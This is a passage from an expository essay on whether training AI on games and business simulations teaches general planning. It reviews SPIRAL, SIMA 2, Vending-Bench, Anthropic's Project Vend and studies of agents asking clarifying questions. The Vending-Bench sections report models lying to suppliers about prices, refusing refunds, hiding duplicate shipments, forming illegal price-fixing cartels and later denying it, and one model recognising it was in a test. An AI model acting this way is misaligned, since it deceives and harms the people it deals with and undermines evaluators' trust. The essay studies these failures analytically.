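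The results on games suggest the same conclusion. The base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 24.5% for random moves. It presumably had trouble making sensible or even legal moves. After training on all three games, it won an average of 59.5% across six games, three of which it had not trained on. But an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for most of the rise.

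Liu and colleagues have a good reply to part of this, because they found that the kind of practice made a difference. If any training at all would bring out the base models' abilities, as random rewards sometimes did for Qwen in mathematics, then any opponent should have worked. But playing against random moves did not help. Playing against a fixed Gemini model improved reasoning at first, but the gains then levelled off even as the trained model's win rate against Gemini kept rising, from zero to 62.5%. The trained model had apparently learned to exploit that one opponent's weaknesses.

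To see which habits of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, look for them in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it. These figures fit the idea that the games taught general habits, but a model that had learned to write longer and more orderly answers for some other reason might show the same pattern.

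The reward for winning did not by itself keep the models reasoning. Self-play is unstable because the same model wins and loses every game, and some roles have an advantage. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the usual result for that role:

A = R − b

Training uses the result of each game minus a running average of results for the same game and role. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win (1) counts as 0.6 and a loss (−1) as −1.4. Without this correction, but with the same rules and reward, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%.

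*Stratagem* (2026) argues that a reward for winning reinforces a rule such as "King beats Queen" as much as the habit of listing cases and calculating expected values, although only the habit is useful outside the game. *Stratagem* therefore gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general and adaptable, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and code. If the method works for the stated reason, the developer had to add a judgement about good reasoning to the reward for winning. *GameSmith* (2026) expands self-play with synthesised games.

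### Similar games and unrelated problems

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on one game helps with similar ones. A model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a game of chance, against models trained only on tic-tac-toe or only on negotiation. The negotiation model won 1.1%. This suggests that the poker model learned about probability from poker, though the three models differed much less against an outside opponent. Each won more than 97% of its games of Pig Dice against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

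*Play to Generalize* (2025) distinguishes more clearly between transfer to new games and transfer to other kinds of tasks. The researchers trained a small Qwen model that can process images on simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The model improved on Atari games it had not seen, and also on mathematics questions with pictures and questions from many academic subjects. Training on two game tasks worked better than training on either alone.

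Researchers have also trained models across many generated environments, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is a collection of programs that generate problems and check the answers in areas such as algebra, cognition and games. To test transfer between areas, the researchers trained a separate model on each one. The model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on cognition, but it did poorly on the games themselves and stopped improving at them early. The researchers think it learned to satisfy several constraints at once. General skill at playing games can't explain the gains, because the model never acquired much of it.

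Later studies build this distinction into their tests. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains models on a wide range of text-based spatial games, then tests them on new versions of those games and on Reasoning Gym problems. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) found that showing a model one solved game before a real-world visual problem lowered its accuracy by 1.34 points on average, though the effect varied by model and kind of reasoning. This is a reason for caution about transfer to real scenes, but the study tested prompting, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training on the games.

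The unrelated problems in these studies are mostly exam questions, which supply the information needed and have answers that a program can check. A shopkeeper planning for the winter has to find information herself and revise her plan when circumstances change. Better algebra scores are evidence of transfer, but only indirect evidence of the planning ability that advocates of broad objectives expect.

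### Agents in virtual worlds

SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, plays games set in simulated worlds. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), its developers started with a small Gemini model and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, paired with instructions such as "craft a stone axe". They then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results could be verified. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Its ten training environments included No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, and Valheim, a survival game.

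DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, which had no large language model at its core, completed tasks in two. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% in ASKA, so the tests were hard for newcomers.

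The developers also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model generated tasks, and another scored each attempt from 0 to 100 against a rubric. In a smaller trial with a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter and eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players. This result needs some discounting, because the Gemini model that supplied the training scores also measured the improvement. After practising on tasks from the first Gemini model, the agent could also build a shelter within an hour when a person told it what to do next, which is a more independent sign of progress. The original SIMA 2 did not get that far.

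In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a trained model that turns a description into an interactive, realistic-looking scene, so nobody has to program the rules. The practice tasks were set in city scenes and mostly involved finding the way to objects. SIMA 2's scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural landscapes that DeepMind had held back from practice. A Gemini model again did the scoring.

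This method comes close to answering Drexler's question about the reward function for a system that learns everything. The developers used one judge for any task someone could describe in words, rather than writing a reward for each task, and adjusted the judge's rubric until its scores agreed with people's preferences. The judge can still be wrong, but it allows practice on a much wider range of tasks than XLand's list of conditions does.

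After its training on gameplay, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the Gemini model it started from on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. DeepMind calls these losses modest, and they would probably have been larger if the developers had not mixed ordinary training data with the gameplay. Still, they are the opposite of what SPIRAL found. This may be because SPIRAL's models wrote out their reasoning before each move, while most of SIMA 2's training data showed which keys to press.

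### How much of the planning came from text

XLand and AdA show that simulation without text can teach an agent to explore, adapt and follow new goals inside the same kind of world. They offer little evidence that agents learn to make long plans this way. In SPIRAL, the models' knowledge of mathematics must have come from pretraining, because playing tic-tac-toe doesn't teach algebra. The games may have taught the models to use that knowledge more carefully.

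SIMA 2 comes closest to separating the two sources.

| What the system learned from | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text and images, without the game training | Two Gemini models | 3.2% and 7.0% success in the ten training environments |
| Games, without a large language model | SIMA 1 | About half of SIMA 2's success rate in the training environments, and 2 of 50 Minecraft categories |
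| Both | SIMA 2 | Close to human success in the training environments, and 26 of 50 Minecraft categories |

The untuned models had trouble acting through a keyboard and mouse at all, so the first row doesn't measure how well Gemini plans. In another demonstration, the larger Gemini Pro read a diagram for building a campfire and gave SIMA 2 step-by-step instructions, which SIMA 2 carried out. The planning there came largely from a model without the game training, and the game training enabled SIMA 2 to carry out the plan. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in French and Mandarin, although all the instructions in its game data were in English.

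On this evidence, the language-model agents seem to have learned most of their planning from text. The comparison is rough, because SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in size, data and use of reinforcement learning as well as in knowledge of text.

A proper control experiment would train four versions of one system, with the same design and number of parameters. One would learn from text, one from games, one from both and one from neither. All four would then attempt the same planning tasks in a world that none of them had seen. The goals would have to come in simple symbols that every version had learned, because a system trained only on games can't understand a written question. All four would also need the same brief practice with the controls, so that researchers didn't mistake trouble with the controls for bad planning.

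Suppose the version with neither kind of training succeeds on 2% of tasks, the text version on 10%, the games version on 15% and the version with both on 60%. The part of the result that depends on the combination is

60 − 10 − 15 + 2 = 37 percentage points

If so, asking what share of the planning came from the simulation would make little sense, because most of the success would require both sources.

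The experiment also needs a fifth version, which learns from text and then plays an equal number of games in which only the next move matters. It would get the same practice at following rules and answering in the right form, but none at planning ahead. If it did as well on the new tasks as the version that played long games, the benefit of game training would have little to do with planning.

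## AI systems given a business to run

The experiments with games had exact goals but did not involve money. Since early 2025, researchers have also had AI systems run simulated businesses, and later real ones, and judged them by what they earned. These projects bear more directly on the argument for broad objectives, but most of them test a model without training it on the results, so its parameters stay fixed throughout.

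The argument for broad objectives is about what a model learns in training. A test can show whether a simulated business takes planning to run and what a model does when told to make as much money as possible, but not what the model would have learned if profit had been its reward.

### How Vending-Bench works

The best-known business simulation is *Vending-Bench*, built by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems. The company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), wanted to know whether a language model can keep doing a simple job properly for a long time. They chose a vending machine because each step in running one is easy.

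The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the internet for popular products and for wholesalers near its address, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. The wholesalers are real companies, but they never see the emails. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the replies using public information about each company. To place an order, the agent sends a list of products, a delivery address and an account number, and the goods reach its storage a few days later.

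The agent can't load the machine itself, so it gives instructions to a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker. This helper moves goods from storage to the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also wait for the next day. Every morning it gets a report of what sold and any new email.

A formula determines how much customers buy. For every product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, a usual number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2, usual sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to 7 cans. If each can costs the agent $1 wholesale, it earns $10 a day at $2, $10.20 at $2.20 (selling 8.5 cans on average)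 and $9.80 at $2.40. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

The score was the agent's net worth at the end of the run, counting its cash, any money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes and consult them. A typical run used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

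### Why early models went bankrupt

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person do the job once, for five hours, with the same instructions and no preparation.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

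Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied widely between runs. Only three of its five runs ended with more than the initial $500, so given its overall average, those three must have averaged about $3,370. In its best run, the model tracked average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the person had missed. It sold nothing in its worst run. With only one human run, it isn't possible to tell how much people vary, although the person thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they tried.

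Most of the failures began with a misunderstanding about deliveries. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected date, and the agent told its helper to restock the machine that morning. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the models often abandoned the business for some other project. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its shortest run, declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and demanded $30,926.50 within one second. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it would move to the next day but didn't use the tool that does so, and it failed to use any tool correctly for about 1,300 messages.

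A full memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling, on average, 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the day memory filled was barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17). In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Easier conditions didn't reliably help either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, because it tended to wait from one day to the next instead of working.

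The models had an exact objective but lacked the judgement to recover from a small mistake. Each of these failures made the score worse, so they are not evidence that a profit goal is badly specified.

### The newest scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the job to a full year and makes it harder. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or offer one thing and deliver another. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

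The company also simplified the score so that agents would know exactly what to optimise. Only the year-end bank balance now counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing. The new score is clearer but leaves out more. As with the corner shop's year-end balance, an agent scores best by letting the shelves run empty in the last few weeks.

The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with the results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

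| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
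| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives a spread of ±$2,094 for one and ±$1,181 for the other. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is large enough to take seriously. Newer models don't always do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5.

No one has published a measured human score for the new version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made. This estimate deserves some caution because the only person known to have tried the original made $344 in profit.

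The best models no longer break down over a long run. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Their remaining weaknesses are more in how they deal with other people. GPT-5.1 was too trusting, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It bought soda at $2.40 a can and once paid a supplier that had already gone out of business.

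Claude Fable 5.2 made the opposite mistake. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported in November that the model finished 12th and had worked out that it was in a test. It doubted that the companies it dealt with were real, and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. It bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, because Andon Labs includes dishonest and failing suppliers in the simulation.

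### What these scores say about training on profit

Andon Labs tests these models but does not train them. Unless their developers privately trained them on similar simulations, the models learned the skills they use to run a simulated vending machine for a year from text, code and other kinds of practice. This suggests that a system can plan a simple business without being rewarded for profit during training. The tests don't show whether a profit reward would have taught the same skills or better ones.

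A high balance is also weak evidence of general planning. Andon Labs attributes the top results partly to buying at good prices, through persistent negotiation or better suppliers. A system could do well by haggling over every order without planning more than a week ahead. A model can also already know the benchmark's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, the three numbers that determine demand in the original simulation. This knowledge didn't earn it a high balance, and it would be useless in a real shop.

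Other simulations cover more of what a company does. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several earlier ones. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each cover one online store, Business Arena covers a shop that sells across borders, and E-Commerce Bench covers up to four online stores that share a warehouse. RetailBench simulates a supermarket. *AutoVend* itself spreads the vending business over several sites and examines how results change with the size of the business. YC-Bench, which *CEO-BENCH* cites alongside Vending-Bench, tests long-term planning and consistent execution.

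*AutoVend* notes that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some benchmarks therefore collect more detail. Business Arena traces gains and losses to particular actions, and E-Commerce Bench scores an agent's abilities in different parts of the business. Such records could distinguish an agent that plans its purchases for the season from one that merely bargains well.

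*AutoVend* describes all of these simulations as ways to evaluate an agent. To test the argument for broad objectives most directly, researchers would train a model on profit in many simulated shops, then give it planning problems that don't involve money, such as a school timetable, and compare it with a copy that wasn't trained in the shops. They would also need to train another copy in the same shops but reward it for something else, such as keeping every shelf full. If that copy improved at timetables just as much, the improvement would be due to practice in the shops rather than the profit reward. Vending-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 include no training of this kind, so their scores don't directly support the claim that training on profit teaches general planning. Training on three small games did improve models' mathematics, but those models were rewarded for winning, not for profit.

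Cost may be one obstacle. A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, so a training method that compares sixteen attempts at the same year would need about 1 to 1.6 billion tokens to obtain sixteen final balances. At customer prices, one simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so sixteen attempts would cost about $1,660 or $12,960. Developers pay less to run their own models, and they could use a smaller model or a shorter simulated period. But the assumption that a simulation provides almost unlimited practice fits a simple game much better than a business in which a language model writes every supplier's email.

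### Lies, refunds and price cartels

Vending-Bench 2 also shows how models behave when profit is all that counts. The prompt casts the agent as the manager of a company's vending machine, to be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter instruction from an earlier test: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". An employee given this instruction might well conclude that some bad behaviour was acceptable.

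Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied in one run when it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price, which would save $350 on 1,000 cans. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

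Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers as well. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments suppliers had sent by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods no one had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

All of this increases the bank balance, at least until the year ends. The score gives no weight to honesty or to customers who wanted refunds, and the models sacrificed both for money, much as the theorem about incomplete proxies suggests. A real wholesaler might phone the other distributor, or remember the lie next year, but because the score stops after twelve months, an agent has little reason to protect its reputation towards the end.

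But models given the same objective did not all behave the same way. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-5.5 also quoted its prices truthfully. So a model can do very well on this benchmark without deceiving suppliers, and the goal alone can't explain why some models deceive them. The models' earlier training must account for much of the difference.

It is harder to tell whether good conduct reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and that the company found none of their deceptive tactics in Opus 4.8's runs. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that a more capable model can be honest and still earn well. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

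In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each gets its own score. This gives them a reason to fix prices.

| Prices | Daily profit of machine A | Daily profit of machine B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $3.00 and sell 10 bottles each | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| A charges $2.50 and sells 16, B charges $3.00 and sells 4 | $24.00 | $8.00 |
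| Both charge $2.50 and sell 11 each | $16.50 | $16.50 |

Both vending machines earn more by agreeing on a price of $3.00 than by competing for customers, but each can gain by breaking the agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in a simulated competition against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. It suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

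Price fixing between competitors is a crime in many countries, including the United States. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that pushed the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. TechFeed points out that Anthropic had just presented Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model. A low rate of deception in general tests did not guarantee lawful business, since firms can fix prices without deceiving each other.

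The pattern changed again within two months. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it continued to lie to suppliers. None of the three models colluded in its four arena games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations that the company runs internally, the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

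Models may behave differently if they realise that the suppliers and customers don't exist. A lie to a fictional wholesaler harms nobody, so a model might treat lying as part of the game. It might also behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is grading it. Claude Fable 5.2 clearly recognised the test. In Futurism's coverage of Claude Opus 4.6, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, says that models now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". He was comparing them with older models that often didn't realise they were AI, so his remark doesn't establish that Claude Opus 4.6 knew its customers were simulated. In the July arena round, the agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, although human names hid which model ran which machine.

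### Claude's shops

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also let Claude run shops with real customers and money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* began in 2025 with a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. Its instructions said that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the internet, send emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs did the physical work.

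Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", the model that ran the shop. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, and The Decoder reports that it also set up a service for advance orders. But it sold goods below cost and gave discounts too freely. Employees talked it into selling cubes of tungsten, an expensive metal, for a small fraction of their price, and the shop lost money.

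In the second phase, Claudius got newer models and better tools, including software to keep track of customers. It expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable, but that it still had legal problems and customers still manipulated Claudius. Because Anthropic kept changing the setup, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools. Anthropic says the gap between a capable system and a completely robust one is still wide.

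In a December 2025 experiment in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, one Claude agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 while another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined.

### Bad objectives and bad judgement

One way to find the source of a failure is to check how it affected profit, the quantity the system was supposed to maximise. If an action lowered profit, a system that pursued the same goal better would have avoided it. If the action raised profit and the owner would still object, the goal left out something she cares about.

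| What the system did | Effect on its balance | Likely source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claudius sold goods below cost | Lowered it | Poor judgement |
| The newsroom agent bought a PlayStation 5 | Lowered it | Poor judgement |
| Claude Fable 5.2 placed only small orders | Lowered it | Poor judgement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 invented a lower price | Raised it | The objective leaves out honesty |
| Grok 4.7 refused refunds | Raised it, at least that year | The objective leaves out customers |
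| Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors | Raised it | The objective leaves out the law |

The documented failures in real shops mostly reflect poor judgement, while failures caused by the objective come mainly from later models in simulations. This fits the safety argument that a faulty goal does little harm until a system is competent enough to pursue it. Claudius, for example, gave in to persuasion too easily to pursue profit ruthlessly. But the later models were more capable and also dealt with simulated suppliers, so either difference could explain the change. A better test would be a strong recent model in a real shop, with suppliers it believed to be real.

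The method also has limits. A loss can be a sensible investment, as when a shop gives discounts to attract regular customers. Claudius's generosity may also have come from its earlier training to be helpful, since a discount helps the customer who asks for one. In that case, the instruction to make a profit was clear enough, but the earlier training interfered with following it.

### Businesses without built-in customers

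Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy it, and could pay Andon Labs to do physical work. The company has since opened a market and a café. Distill Intelligence reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, and that it accepted a loss on one event for the publicity. The sales figure doesn't show whether the business made a profit.

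Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a more demanding project, in which AI models invent a business as well as run it and compete to make the most profit in the real world. One set of standings covers fifteen businesses, including a translation service, a maker of funeral programmes and a shop called Santa Picked Up. All fifteen were losing money, with combined losses of $2,742. Together they had made 12 sales, and ten had sold nothing. New companies often lose money at first, so these standings can't show how the businesses will end up.

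Vending-Bench makes it easy to find customers. Its formula gives every product a usual number of daily sales, so an agent that stocks cola at a reasonable price will sell some. Real customers may never visit a new company's website, however well the agent manages its stock. A system trained on profit in the simulation could practise ordering and pricing for thousands of simulated years without having to find out whether anyone wanted what it sold.

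## Vague instructions at the time of use

The models in Andon Labs' businesses had the exact goal of making money. Most people who use a general-purpose system give it a less exact goal. They type a sentence or two to an already trained model and expect it to work out the rest.

Suppose the shop owner writes "Sort out the dairy supplier". In her inbox the system finds an unpaid invoice for $180, two complaints about sour milk and a cheaper offer from another dairy. It could guess that she wants the invoice paid, which is sensible if a wrong guess does little harm. It could ask her which problem she means, which helps if she knows the answer and is easy to reach. If she hasn't decided what she wants from a dairy, the system would do better to offer options, such as switching or asking the current supplier for a discount. It could also refuse to act for now, which is useful when nobody can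 reach her and the next step, such as cancelling a contract, is hard to reverse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work that found similar responses to incomplete requests, including hedging, refusal and clarification.

Asking a clarifying question works only if the user has an answer. An instruction is incomplete if the user knows which document she means, such as an invoice, but didn't say so, and vague if she would have to think about what she means. Nearly all the controlled studies concern incomplete instructions, because researchers need a right answer to score the result.

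### What models guess correctly

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Still, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

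The models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in special circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A shop system would probably be polite in an email to the dairy without being told to, but it might not check whether the dairy delivers on public holidays.

A model that guesses unstated requirements correctly can also stop doing so when its developer updates it. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on about 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim.

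Accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew, so writing everything down isn't a complete solution. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by 4.8% on average with methods that tested each requirement separately. One of these methods chose which requirements to state and which to leave to the model, and made the prompts 43% shorter.

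### Coding agents that can ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, removing most of the detail. Agents worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who had the full text and answered questions. In the third condition, the prompt required agents to ask questions.

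After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full descriptions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These figures overstate how much asking helped. For example, an agent that solves 50% of problems with full details, 30% without them and 40% after asking has reached 80% of its full performance but recovered only half of the 20 percentage points it lost.

In a separate experiment, the agents received either the complete or the incomplete description at random and could choose whether to ask questions. When the prompt said only that questions were allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the incomplete descriptions. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly for only 3% of the complete descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder, which solves coding problems about as well, never asked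 a question under any wording of the prompt.

Newer models still miss many gaps in their instructions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a database question might ask about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how quick. Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. In the table, a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

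| Model and kind of task | Gaps it asked about | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 61.2% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 59.2% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 22.7% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 34.6% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 36.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
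| GPT-5.4, programming | 27.0% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models can do the work but lack judgement about when to ask. That seems right, but the scoring magnifies the problem. An agent must resolve every gap to pass, so it can notice most of what is missing and still fail most of the tasks. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts, and has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That 36% is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% on databases.

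In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could already do. On MCP-Atlas, a set of software-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 47%, then rose to 78% when it could ask questions. Models differed greatly in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its MCP-Atlas attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on a set of programming tasks. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be worse than omission. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to assume confidently that they knew which file was meant, whereas a missing detail was sometimes easier to notice.

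*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67 projects, and Claude Opus 5 completed 63. That difference is well within the margin of error, and GPT-6 Astra had helped to write the tasks and tests. Every agent was instructed to clarify the requirements, so the results don't show how often these models would notice a gap in them unprompted.

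Li and colleagues tested two smaller models under three conditions to measure how much asking helps.

| Model | Without asking | After asking | With full requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Some of the remaining loss comes from questions the agents never asked, but across the nine models in the study, agents also gave wrong accounts of 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) likewise attributes only part of the loss to missing information, since agents also have to organise scattered answers, remember them and turn them into decisions about the software.

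Better general reasoning may not make models better at clarifying vague requests. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning did not consistently improve clarification, and that performance dropped sharply as requests became more ambiguous. Training models specifically to clarify requests looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask relevant questions and cover more of the missing information. The model also completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases.

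All of these simulated users have definite goals. Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if it could be resolved in only one correct way, and Li and colleagues left out design work that was hard to judge objectively. In Li and colleagues' study, a second model also checked each of the simulated client's replies before the agent received it. A real shop owner may answer late, contradict herself or say that she doesn't know.

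### When a question is worth its cost

Pu and colleagues list three costs of asking: it interrupts someone, it delays the work, and too many questions make people trust the system less. An ideal agent would ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs. If the answer would settle the matter, a simple version of this rule is to ask when

(1 − p) · L > c

where p is the chance that the system's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking.

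Suppose the system is 90% sure that "Sort out the dairy supplier" means paying the invoice. If the owner was actually withholding payment because of the sour milk, paying would cost her about $40 in bargaining power. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × $40 = $4. Answering a question would take five minutes of her time, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour, so the system should ask. If a wrong guess would cost only $10, the expected loss would be $1, and the system should pay the invoice without asking.

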